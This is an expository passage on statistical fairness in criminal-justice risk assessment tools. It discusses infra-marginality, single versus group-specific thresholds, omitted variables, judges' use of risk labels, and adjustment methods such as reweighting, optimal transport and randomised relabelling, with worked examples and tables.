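Economists call this problem infra-marginality, and it complicated tests for discrimination in human decisions long before anyone applied the idea to algorithms. The margin is the point where the decision changes, which for a classifier is its threshold. Comparing people close to the threshold shows what standard each group faces, but an error rate averages over a whole row of the table, including many people whose risk is far from the threshold.

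Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that gaps in error rates therefore reflect the groups' risk distributions (how many people are at each level of risk) more than the quality of the decisions. Their objection covers every proportion in the confusion table, including the prediction errors. In the running example, the prediction errors match under the single threshold only because everyone above it has the same risk. If some of group B's flagged members had an 80 percent risk, its high-risk labels would be more reliable than group A's, with no change in the threshold.

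Their most telling case is a change in policing. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people who pose little risk of violence. In the running example, this might add 600 people at 20 percent risk to group B. Of these, 480 would not be re-arrested, so the false positive rate would fall from 67 percent to 320/960, or 33 percent. This would exactly match group A's rate, even though the classifier would treat the original 1,000 people as before and another 600 people would have been arrested.

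Two groups can have different risk distributions even when their base rates are the same, as in Hedden's coin example. When the base rates differ, the risk distributions must differ too, whatever predictors the developer chooses, because a group's average risk equals its base rate.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) published a longer version of the paper with a medical example, in which flagging people is meant to help them. They estimated the risk of diabetes from age, weight relative to height, and race, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of White Americans had the disease. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, they would screen 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 percent of White Americans without it. To screen equal shares of the two groups overall, doctors would need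 thresholds of about 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for White Americans. Some Asian patients would then miss a test that doctors would give to White patients at lower risk.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that such conflicts are the normal case. If risk varies continuously within each group, then for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximizes net benefit has equal false positive rates or equal predicted shares. "Almost every" is a technical term here. Exceptions exist, such as two groups with identical distributions, but a small change in either distribution would usually make the rates or shares unequal. Because the theorem concerns only exact equality, explaining the size of a gap, such as 20 points, still requires examining the actual distributions.

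### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Like the formula for setting a cost ratio, their argument weighs the expected costs of each decision. If a detention costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when

r > c/b.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50 percent risk of a crime. This calculation does not include race, so using a different threshold for one group means detaining some people when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, or releasing some when the benefit exceeds the harm.

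If one detention in the running example does 1 unit of harm and one prevented crime brings 2 units of benefit, detaining a person at 60 percent risk has an expected net benefit of 0.2 units, and detaining a person at 20 percent risk has an expected net harm of 0.6 units. The lottery loses 80 units of expected net benefit by releasing 400 people at 60 percent risk. Equalising upwards, by detaining 250 people at 20 percent risk in group A, does 150 units of expected net harm.

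Corbett-Davies and Goel add that these losses fall partly on the group the adjustment is meant to help, because victims of violent crime often belong to the offender's community. If harms and benefits mostly stay within each community and are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community.

They estimated the thresholds needed to equalise false positive rates for forecasts of violent re-arrest in Broward County. If the best threshold is 25 percent, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one more violent crime, equal rates would require thresholds of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for White defendants. A White defendant at 20 percent risk would then be jailed, while a Black defendant at 30 percent would be released. (One sentence in the paper assigns the two thresholds to the opposite groups, which must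 be a slip, because the paper later describes the standard for White defendants as too strict.)

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required equal error rates for pretrial tools. If it had passed, developers might have had to adopt thresholds like these.

### Two replies

The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. If the estimates are biased, applying one threshold to them can hold defendants to different standards of actual risk. Errors in the recorded outcome are one source of bias, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call them "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Even when outcomes are recorded perfectly, a tool that counts past drug arrests will overestimate the risk of Black defendants if police arrest them more often than White defendants for the same number of sales.

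If the outcome data are accurate, a developer can correct this by having the tool give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. The tool must then use race as an input, which many agencies would be reluctant to allow. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single threshold for scores corrected in this way, and their argument gives much less support to a common threshold on race-blind scores.

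The other reply accepts the estimates but objects to the burden on group B. Under the single threshold, 80 percent of group B's members are labelled high-risk, including two-thirds of the members who would never be re-arrested. Officials chose that threshold. If they had set it at 65 percent, the classifier would flag nobody, and both groups' false positive rates would be zero. Someone in group B could reasonably ask why officials chose a threshold that labels most of her neighbours high-risk.

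The cost formula can account for part of this complaint. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a White one, a possibility they credit to Huq, and that this could justify separate thresholds. If each detention in group B did 30 percent more harm than one in group A, perhaps because so many of group B's members are already in jail, the formula would put group B's threshold at 65 percent. Everyone in group B would then be released, while half of group A would still be detained. A single threshold is therefore best only if there is evidence that detention does about the same harm in both groups.

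Neither reply shows that the false positive rate measures equal treatment. Group B could have a rate of 67 percent even if people at identical risk were treated identically, though the burden may still be unjust. But the replies do give reason to doubt that a policy is fair just because everyone faces the same threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves want officials to separate the estimate of risk from the decision about how to respond, since even a correct estimate of a 20 percent risk of violence doesn't settle whether to detain, supervise or offer help.

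Public opinion gives limited guidance. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection systems for two unnamed races. Participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both races when systems trained on each race separately were equally accurate, or when they weren't told how accurate the separate systems were. When the separate systems differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a combined system that kept the difference as fairer. The result may not carry over to defendants, because the scenario didn't involve jail and the study recruited mainly through an engineering department, student residences and data-science groups.

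### Information the classifier leaves out

So far every estimate in the running example has been as good as possible. Now suppose the classifier is missing a variable that would split 500 of the 800 people at 60 percent in group B into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent risk and the other with a 30 percent risk. The other 300 would stay at 60 percent if the variable were added.

Nothing in group B's table changes, because 250 people at 90 percent and 250 at 30 percent produce 300 re-arrests, as 500 people at 60 percent would. But the single threshold now flags 250 people whose risk is well below it. Including the variable would free them from the label:

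| | Group A | Group B, variable left out | Group B, variable used |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at 30% risk who are flagged | none | 250 | none |
| False positive rate (%) | 33 | 67 | 30 |
| False negative rate (%) | 25 | 8 | 22 |
| High-risk labels wrong (%) | 40 | 40 | 26 |
| Low-risk labels wrong (%) | 20 | 20 | 26 |

Using the variable makes false positive rates nearly equal but makes high-risk labels less reliable for one group than for the other. An analyst who relied on prediction errors would have accepted the classifier that wrongly flagged 250 people and questioned the one that did not wrongly flag them.

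The tables can even match completely. Suppose both groups have 500 people with a score of 20 percent and 500 with a score of 60 percent, but the 500 with the higher score in group B are a hidden mix of 250 people whose risk is 90 percent and 250 whose risk is 30 percent. Every cell is then the same in both groups, and the scores are calibrated in both, since 60 percent of the people with a score of 60 percent are re-arrested. Yet half of the people labeled high-risk in group B would lose that label if the classifier used the missing variable.

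A decision-maker can deliberately discriminate while using scores that are calibrated by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. It ignores income and credit history and scores people only by postcode. If Black and White applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But Black applicants who would easily qualify on their own records are refused if they live in areas with many defaults. The practice resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans in minority neighbourhoods.

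Leaving out information can also lower a group's false positive rate. Using their own risk estimates for Black defendants in Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel merged more and more low-risk and high-risk people and gave each merged set its average score. The AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people, started at .76 for Black defendants, slightly above the .75 for White defendants. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to .57, barely better than chance. They called the Black defendants whom the degraded tool still flagged "simply unlucky".

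Omitting information raised the false positive rate in group B because the merged people had an average risk of 60 percent, above the threshold, so merging moved low-risk people over it. Omission lowered the rate in Broward County because Black defendants there had an average risk of 21 percent, below the 25 percent threshold, so merging moved high-risk people under it. The direction of a gap in false positive rates therefore does not show which group the classifier has poorer information about.

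Sex is one variable that COMPAS omits when estimating the risk of re-arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55 percent of women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in *Loomis* because it makes the estimates more accurate.

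No final list of variables gives everyone's "real" risk. Another fact might move someone's estimated risk from 30 percent to 10 or 50 percent, and with perfect foresight everyone would be at 0 or 100. "People of equal risk" therefore always means people whose risk is equal given certain information, which is the reference class problem that Hu raised about calibration. The objection that a classifier leaves out a variable is strongest when the variable was available, officials could properly use it, and leaving it out hurt one group more.

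### Evidence from outside the tables

To see how a classifier treats people of equal risk, an analyst needs each person's risk estimate as well as their label. The first step is to check calibration by group, because without it equal scores do not mean equal risk. Race-blind scores can fail this check badly. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues removed race from their diabetes model, a nominal risk threshold of 1.5 percent corresponded to an actual risk of about 1 percent for White patients and 3 percent for Asian patients.

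Checking calibration alone would not reveal the lottery, because group B's scores are correct and only the labels differ. The analyst also has to plot each group's risk distribution and calculate the share of people flagged at each level of risk. With one threshold, that share jumps from zero to 100 percent at the same point in both groups. The analyst can also use the distributions to estimate the expected error gap. If a single threshold would produce false positive rates of 33 and 67 percent, and the actual rates match, the mix of risk levels in each group accounts for the whole gap.

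*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a classifier's labels depart from those that one threshold on true risk would give, where zero means complete agreement. In the running example, the lottery changes 400 of the 2,000 labels. Since nobody observes true risk, the measure's accuracy depends on how well true risk is estimated.

When the vendor won't release the threshold, an analyst can look for a difference between groups by comparing re-arrest rates among the least risky people flagged in each. Suppose a tool flags 200 people in each group. In group A, 100 have a 55 percent risk of re-arrest and 100 have a 65 percent risk. In group B, 100 are at 35 percent and 100 at 85 percent. High-risk labels are wrong 40 percent of the time in both groups. But the least risky people flagged are re-arrested at a rate of 55 percent in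 group A and 35 percent in group B, which suggests that group B faces a lower threshold. The analyst should then check whether the tool leaves people at 35 percent risk unflagged in group A.

This comparison is imprecise because it uses only a narrow band of cases. With 100 people per group near a threshold of 50 percent, the difference in re-arrest rates has a standard error of about seven points. Gaps of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

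None of these checks would find the 250 people hidden in group B, because the classifier gives them the same score as everyone else at 60 percent. To find them, the analyst needs the list of predictors and, ideally, data on variables the developer considered and rejected. A direct test is to add a variable to the model and see whether it splits one group's scores much more than the other's. This works here because the example assumes outcomes are recorded perfectly. If arrests are a biased record, a variable can split the scores because it tracks where police patrol.

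### From label to decision

Judges decide who goes to jail, and they can respond differently to the same risk label. In Kentucky, labels and release decisions were only loosely connected. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a tool used there that gave defendants up to 24 points for facts such as a pending case (7 points) or no settled local address (2). Judges saw only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In the spring of 2011, 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases.

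In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants with low and moderate scores, without changing how the tool calculated the scores. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high, before and after the law. She estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for cases near the line. She argues that this happened because judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if a release goes wrong. If the defendants and their behaviour stayed the same, the tool's confusion table would have been the same before and after the law.

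The same freedom lets race affect the outcome. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, from 2025, covers 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023. The city's tool estimates whether defendants will return to court, not whether police will re-arrest them, and it recommends release without conditions for most people. It made this recommendation for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77 percent of White defendants charged with violent felonies. The table shows what judges did when the tool recommended release in violent felony cases.

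| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without conditions (%) | 26 | 32 | 43 |
| Bail set or held in jail (%) | 44 | 39 | 29 |

The tool's predicted shares differed by one point between Black and White defendants, but the judges' decisions differed by 17 points. Data Collaborative for Justice links the larger gap to judges giving extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted and which are correlated with race. This is different from judges interpreting the same recommendation differently by race, though Black defendants are more likely to be harmed by either. The recommendation also covers a wide range of estimates, so two people who received it could have different estimated risks.

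In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia's sentencing tool for non-violent offenders, comparing Black and White defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Among defendants whose scores were too high for the tool to recommend an alternative to jail or prison, judges granted one anyway in 16 percent of cases. They were about three percentage points less likely to do so for Black defendants than for White defendants. Among low-risk defendants, the racial difference was not statistically significant.

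A later analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, by Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues, found the gap among low-risk offenders instead. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges more often refused the recommended alternative to low-risk Black offenders, who missed out on probation 6 percent more often than similar White offenders and received jail terms that averaged a month longer. Both studies found that judges used the tool less generously for Black defendants.

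Evidence from the federal courts is more encouraging. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* examined more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 and found that racial disparities in recommendations to detain fell by 75 percent, with a lasting drop after the courts fully adopted a risk tool in 2011. The timing suggests that the tool helped, but other changes in those years could have contributed.

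Making judges follow the tool would not necessarily remove the disparity either. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance in Virginia and estimated that the probability of incarceration would have risen by 3.7 percentage points for Black defendants relative to White defendants, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they assumed that some low-risk defendants would serve short jail terms instead of none.

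## Tables that have been made to match

Most of the comparisons so far used classifiers that had not been adjusted to make the groups' proportions match. A developer can also produce a match deliberately by changing the training data, how the test cases are counted, or the forecasts themselves. These adjustments affect defendants very differently, but the resulting tables can look alike. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) construct two scoring systems with the same joint pattern of scores, outcomes and group membership. One scores people partly by their group, and the other only by a fact, such as wealth, that directly affects the outcome. Anyone judging a match therefore needs to know how it was produced.

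### Training on White defendants only

Berk and Elzarka doubted that nearly identical confusion tables from a classifier trained on both groups together would satisfy people who regard the whole criminal justice system as biased, so they tried to design a method that addressed that complaint. They reasoned that if the system favours White defendants, a classifier trained only on White defendants should extend the same advantage to everyone. The classifier learns which White defendants police arrest again, then treats a Black defendant like a White defendant with the same age, record and charges.

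Along with this training, they replaced each Black defendant's number of prior arrests with its square root and gave violent re-arrests less weight in training. The percentages below come from the counts in their test-data tables.

| | White, White-only training | Black, White-only training | Black, square roots | White, violence down-weighted | Black, violence down-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
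| Violent arrest recorded | 7.3 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Violent arrest forecast | 9.5 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| No arrest forecast | 58.9 | 53.9 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 51.4 |
| Violence forecast among people with no arrest | 7.1 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Violent arrests missed | 76.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong | 82.1 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
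| All forecasts that were right | 58.4 | 52.2 | 47.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |

Training the classifier only on White defendants did not make the two groups' confusion tables match. The classifier forecast a violent arrest for 16 percent of Black defendants and just under 10 percent of White defendants (9 percent in the draft). These forecasts were about equally reliable for both groups. But among people with no new arrest, the classifier wrongly forecast a violent arrest for 12 percent of Black defendants and 7 percent of White defendants. The printed classification errors for these people, .36 and .30, make the disparity look smaller because they also include wrong forecasts of a non-violent arrest, which were almost equally common in both groups.

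### Discounting arrests

Some critics think that policing has inflated Black defendants' arrest records, perhaps by a factor of two. Berk and Elzarka halved the prior arrests in the Black test data, which changed almost nothing. They had expected this because halving is a linear transformation, which would be a good reason if they had refitted the classifier to the halved counts. But in a tree that is already fitted and splits people by whether they have more than three arrests, halving moves a person with six to the other branch. More likely, few people crossed a cutoff that changed their forecast.

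Taking square roots shrinks long records more, so nine arrests count as three, while a single arrest still counts as one. This should have helped Black defendants, but forecasts of violence rose from 16 to 21 percent. Forecasts of no arrest hardly changed, and forecasts of a non-violent arrest fell from 30 to 26 percent, so on balance the adjustment moved people from the non-violent class to the violent one. Berk and Elzarka suspect that the classifier performed badly because they trained it on ordinary counts. The error rate for Black defendants with no arrest also rose, from .36 to .39 according to the counts, though the draft misprints the new figure as .30.

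Giving violent re-arrests less weight in training worked better by their standards. The classifier now forecast violence for 5 percent of Black defendants and 3 percent of White defendants, and they suggested that the remaining differences might have no policy importance. The gap fell from six percentage points to under three, but the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2, so Black defendants were now twice as likely as White defendants to receive a forecast of violence. The gap in forecasts of no arrest barely changed, since most of the people who lost the violent label received the non-violent one.

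The classifier made the two groups' tables match by almost stopping its forecasts of violence, and it missed more than 90 percent of violent re-arrests in both groups. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, because violent re-arrests are rare and ignoring them loses few correct forecasts. The groups' actual base rates stayed about four percentage points apart. Berk and Elzarka recognise that discounting re-arrests also discounts the harm to victims. In the city that supplied their data, 92 percent of homicide victims in 2018 were African American.

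### Whether White-only training clears the classifier

Berk and Kuchibhotla claim that a classifier cannot be responsible for racial unfairness if it was trained only on data from White defendants. They attribute any remaining disparity to differences between Black and White defendants in the predictors it uses.

This argument does not account for the possibility that a rule fitted to one group will fit another badly. Suppose two-thirds of defendants are Black, and that police re-arrest 60 percent of White defendants with at least three prior arrests but only 42 percent of Black defendants with that record. A classifier trained only on White defendants estimates the risk for anyone with that record at 60 percent. With a threshold of .50, it flags them all, and 58 percent of the Black defendants it flags are not re-arrested. A classifier trained on both groups would estimate the risk at 48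 percent and flag nobody with that record. The Black defendants would be labeled high-risk because the developer left Black defendants out of the training data.

The researchers' own work supports the objection. Berk and Kuchibhotla call it "implausible" that Black and White defendants with the same recorded predictors have the same chance of arrest, but a rule trained on White defendants would fit both groups only if this were roughly true. In a later paper with Tchetgen Tchetgen, they give the example of gang membership, which might predict crime only in poor neighbourhoods. A classifier trained on people from richer areas would not learn this.

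The argument also proves too much. Berk and Kuchibhotla accept that a classifier trained only on Black defendants would be equally free of blame, but they reject that option because it would probably leave White defendants worse off. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on people from another country could not be unfair to Americans.

In Berk and Elzarka's tables, the White-trained classifier correctly classified about 58 percent of White defendants and 52 percent of Black defendants. This gap is consistent with the classifier fitting Black defendants poorly, but their outcomes might simply be harder to predict. To test which explanation is right, an analyst could train a second classifier with Black defendants included and compare both classifiers on the same Black test cases. The pooled-training tables cannot show which is right because their race labels may be wrong.

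### Reweighting the table

Berk and Kuchibhotla also trained only on White defendants for their 2021 forecasts of violent arrest, which had a target cost ratio of 8 to 1. They then reweighted the Black defendants in the test data to resemble the White ones.

To give the Black defendants the same mix of predictors as the White defendants, they trained another classifier to estimate the probability p that a person with given predictors is White. Each Black defendant then counts in the table in proportion to p/(1 − p), so those whose predictors are more typical of White defendants count more. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 600 of the Black defendants and 300 of the White defendants are under 25. A Black defendant under 25 gets a weight of 300/600 = 0.5, and an older one gets 700/400 = 1.75. The weighted Black group then has the same age mix as the White group. If the risk classifier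 flags everyone under 25, the share of Black defendants it appears to flag falls from 60 to 30 percent, though it still flags the same 600 people.

The next table gives their published counts, with the proportions recalculated.

| | White | Black, as counted | Black, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence forecast and recorded | 1,975 | 7,357 | 5,157 |
| Violence forecast, not recorded | 11,246 | 34,206 | 24,255 |
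| Violence not forecast, but recorded | 1,527 | 4,137 | 4,549 |
| Violence neither forecast nor recorded | 31,630 | 55,791 | 67,578 |
| Base rate (%) | 7.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Predicted share for violence (%) | 28.5 | 41.0 | 29.0 |
| False positive rate (%) | 26.2 | 38.0 | 26.4 |
| False negative rate (%) | 43.6 | 36.0 | 46.9 |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong (%) | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Forecasts of no violence that were wrong (%) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
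| False positives per false negative | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

Before reweighting, forecasts of violence were wrong about equally often for both groups, but the classifier flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of White defendants, both overall and among those with no violent arrest. Reweighting nearly eliminated the gaps in false positive rates and in the share of defendants predicted to be violent. Berk and Kuchibhotla wrote that there was "no longer any evidence of unfairness" and found it hard to imagine that anyone who saw the weighted table would complain.

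The tables match less closely than the printed margins suggest. The printed false negative rates differ by one point, but the White figure is a misprint, and the rates calculated from the counts differ by three points. The heading of the reweighted table still gives a base rate of 11.3 percent, although the weights lowered it to 9.6 percent. The cost ratios, which the paper does not compare, are further apart after the reweighting.

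The weighting did not change any defendant's forecast, so the classifier still forecast violence for the same 41,563 Black defendants. Berk and Kuchibhotla call the weighting "a diagnostic procedure not a remedy". It is meant to identify which predictors account for the gap, and here they were mainly the defendant's age and age at first adult charge. The difference in prior arrests for violence hardly changed, because that predictor did little to distinguish Black from White defendants when the two estimated the weights.

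Even as a diagnosis, the equal predicted shares are weak evidence about the classifier. Any rule that uses only the listed predictors, even one that flags everyone with an arrest for loitering, will flag equal shares of two groups whose predictors have been made identical. The base rates are more informative because they need not match even when the predictors do. Reweighting cut the gap between them from 3.8 points to 2.0. Either the weights left some differences in the predictors, or Black defendants had more violent arrests than White defendants with similar records, which would mean that the White-trained rule did not fit both groups.

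### Mapping Black defendants' records onto White ones

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. In their paper with Tchetgen Tchetgen, Berk and colleagues changed the forecasts by using it to replace each Black defendant's predictors before giving them to a classifier trained on White defendants. In their illustration, a Black defendant aged 18 with three robbery arrests, the first at 14, might receive the values of a White defendant aged 20 with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

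If X is a Black defendant's set of predictors and T(X) its replacement, the method looks for the T that minimises the average of

‖X − T(X)‖²,

the squared distance between the old and new values, on the condition that the replaced values have the same distribution as White defendants' predictors. Suppose five Black defendants are 18, 20, 22, 30 and 40 years old, and five White defendants are 20, 23, 26, 32 and 41. Pairing them in order of age gives a total squared distance of 4 + 9 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 34. Leaving the 20-year-old at 20 and moving the 18-year-old to 23 would give 46, so the method pairs them in order. With 21 predictors no single order exists, and a computer has to search for the best pairing. Berk and colleagues ran out of memory at 5,000 people and used 4,000. They then fitted random forests to the results, so that the procedure could also map the records of new defendants.

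Each forecast was a prediction set, which lists one or both outcomes and should include the true one about 95 percent of the time. The set contained only "no violent arrest" for 58 percent of White defendants and 54 percent of Black defendants, and only "violent arrest" for 3 percent of each group. The remaining sets contained both outcomes, meaning that the data were not enough to choose between them. The two groups' forecasts therefore differed by at most four percentage points in each category.

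The paper doesn't report how accurate the new forecasts were against Black defendants' own outcomes, but the identity for predicted shares gives an idea of how much accuracy they might lose. Suppose the mapped classifier flagged 28.5 percent of Black defendants and had a false positive rate of 26.2 percent, both the same as for White defendants in the 2021 table. With a base rate of 11.3 percent, it would miss 54 percent of violent arrests among Black defendants, compared with 44 percent among White defendants.

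An appendix contains two closely matching confusion tables, but the recorded outcomes had been mapped along with the predictors. The table for Black defendants shows a violent-arrest rate of 7.5 percent, when the actual rate was about 11 percent. Its outcomes effectively come from White defendants, so a very poor classifier would also have produced a match. The table therefore cannot establish even internal fairness.

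Whether the mapping is justified depends on why the records differ. If heavier policing lengthened Black defendants' arrest records, shortening them may bring the forecasts closer to actual behaviour. But the method also removes the difference in age, which policing cannot have caused. It requires officials to use race, since a Black and a White defendant with identical records can get different forecasts.

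### Relabelling people at random

Hardt and colleagues leave the classifier and the predictors alone and change some of the labels. Within each group, an agency keeps a flag with probability k and adds one to an unflagged person with probability m. The new rates are

new FPR = k × FPR + m × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + m × (1 − TPR).

A computer then chooses k and m for each group so that both rates match with the lowest total penalty for errors. If a missed violent arrest counts as eight times as bad as a false alarm, then on Berk and Kuchibhotla's unweighted counts the method would randomly flag 15 percent of the White defendants whom the classifier had not flagged. It would also remove the flag from 1.6 percent of the flagged Black defendants.

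| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (%) | 26 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| False negative rate (%) | 44 | 37 | 36 | 37 |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong (%) | 85 | 88 | 82 | 82 |
| Forecasts of no violence that were wrong (%) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Both error rates now match, but Black defendants have gained almost nothing. The agency has labelled about 5,000 more White defendants as violent, and around 4,800 of them had no arrest for a violent crime. The weighted total of errors has risen by about 4 percent, and forecasts of violence now differ more in reliability between the two groups.

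A developer who has risk scores instead of labels can set a separate threshold for each group, and may need to randomise only between two thresholds. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores, for a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers repay. The lender earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit with one threshold for everybody, 92.8 percent when people who would repay had the same chance of a loan in every racial group, and 80.2 percent when both error rates were equal across groups. The last figure is low because the lender cannot classify any group more accurately than the one that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by collecting better data. In a court, much of the burden would fall on the people who received a label at random.

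Similar corrections to COMPAS change the forecasts for both groups. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) limited the gaps in both error rates to five points, and the resulting gaps were five points for false positives and three for false negatives. It raised the false positive rate for White defendants and lowered it for Black defendants, and did the opposite with false negative rates. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) instead built the constraint into training, so the finished classifier does not need to use race. In its simulations, this approach reduced accuracy by about 5 percent more than methods that used race.

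Correcting forecasts after training can, in principle, fail badly. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than a second fact does. Suppose group membership is right for 95 percent of people and the second fact for 90 percent. If the classifier can use only one predictor, training will select group membership, and no later correction can then equalise the error rates without making the classifier useless. A classifier that used the second fact would have been right for 90 percent of people and had equal error rates without any correction.

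Such cases may be rare in practice. For *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on census data. They found that they could match or beat every other method they tested, at every level of equality in error rates, by taking the most accurate model and giving each group its own threshold. They add that their results don't address whether anyone should equalise error rates.

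Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that an agency that also wants calibrated estimates can equalise only one kind of error, or one weighted combination of the two. The best way to do this is to withhold information about some randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group and give each of them the group's average risk. Pleiss and colleagues expect most criminal justice practitioners to object to using chance in this way.

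### A coin flip

Berk and Elzarka point out that, in the extreme case, a magistrate could achieve perfect equality by flipping a coin for every defendant. Everyone would have the same chance of release, but many dangerous people would go free and many harmless ones would go to jail. Berk and colleagues add that critics could rightly call the magistrate capricious.

If the coin flags half of each group, the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the predicted share and the overall error are all 50 percent, whatever the base rates. But the people it flags are a random sample of their group, so the prediction errors depend only on the base rate. With the base rates in the 2021 tables, forecasts of violence would be wrong for 92 percent of the White defendants who received them and 89 percent of the Black defendants. Forecasts of no violence would be wrong for 8 percent of the White defendants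 who received them and 11 percent of the Black defendants. The ratio of false positives to false negatives would also differ, at 12 to 1 for White defendants and 8 to 1 for Black defendants.

The coin is also much less accurate than a trained classifier. A coin weighted to flag 28.5 percent of White defendants, the same share as Berk and Kuchibhotla's classifier, would flag about 1,000 of the 3,502 with a violent arrest. The classifier flagged 1,975 of them.

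TPR − FPR measures how far a classifier is from a coin flip, which scores zero. In the relabelling example, it falls from 30 to 26 points for White defendants and stays at about 26 for Black defendants. A reader with the tables from before and after an adjustment can use this measure to tell whether the error rates match because the forecasts improved for one group or got worse for the other.
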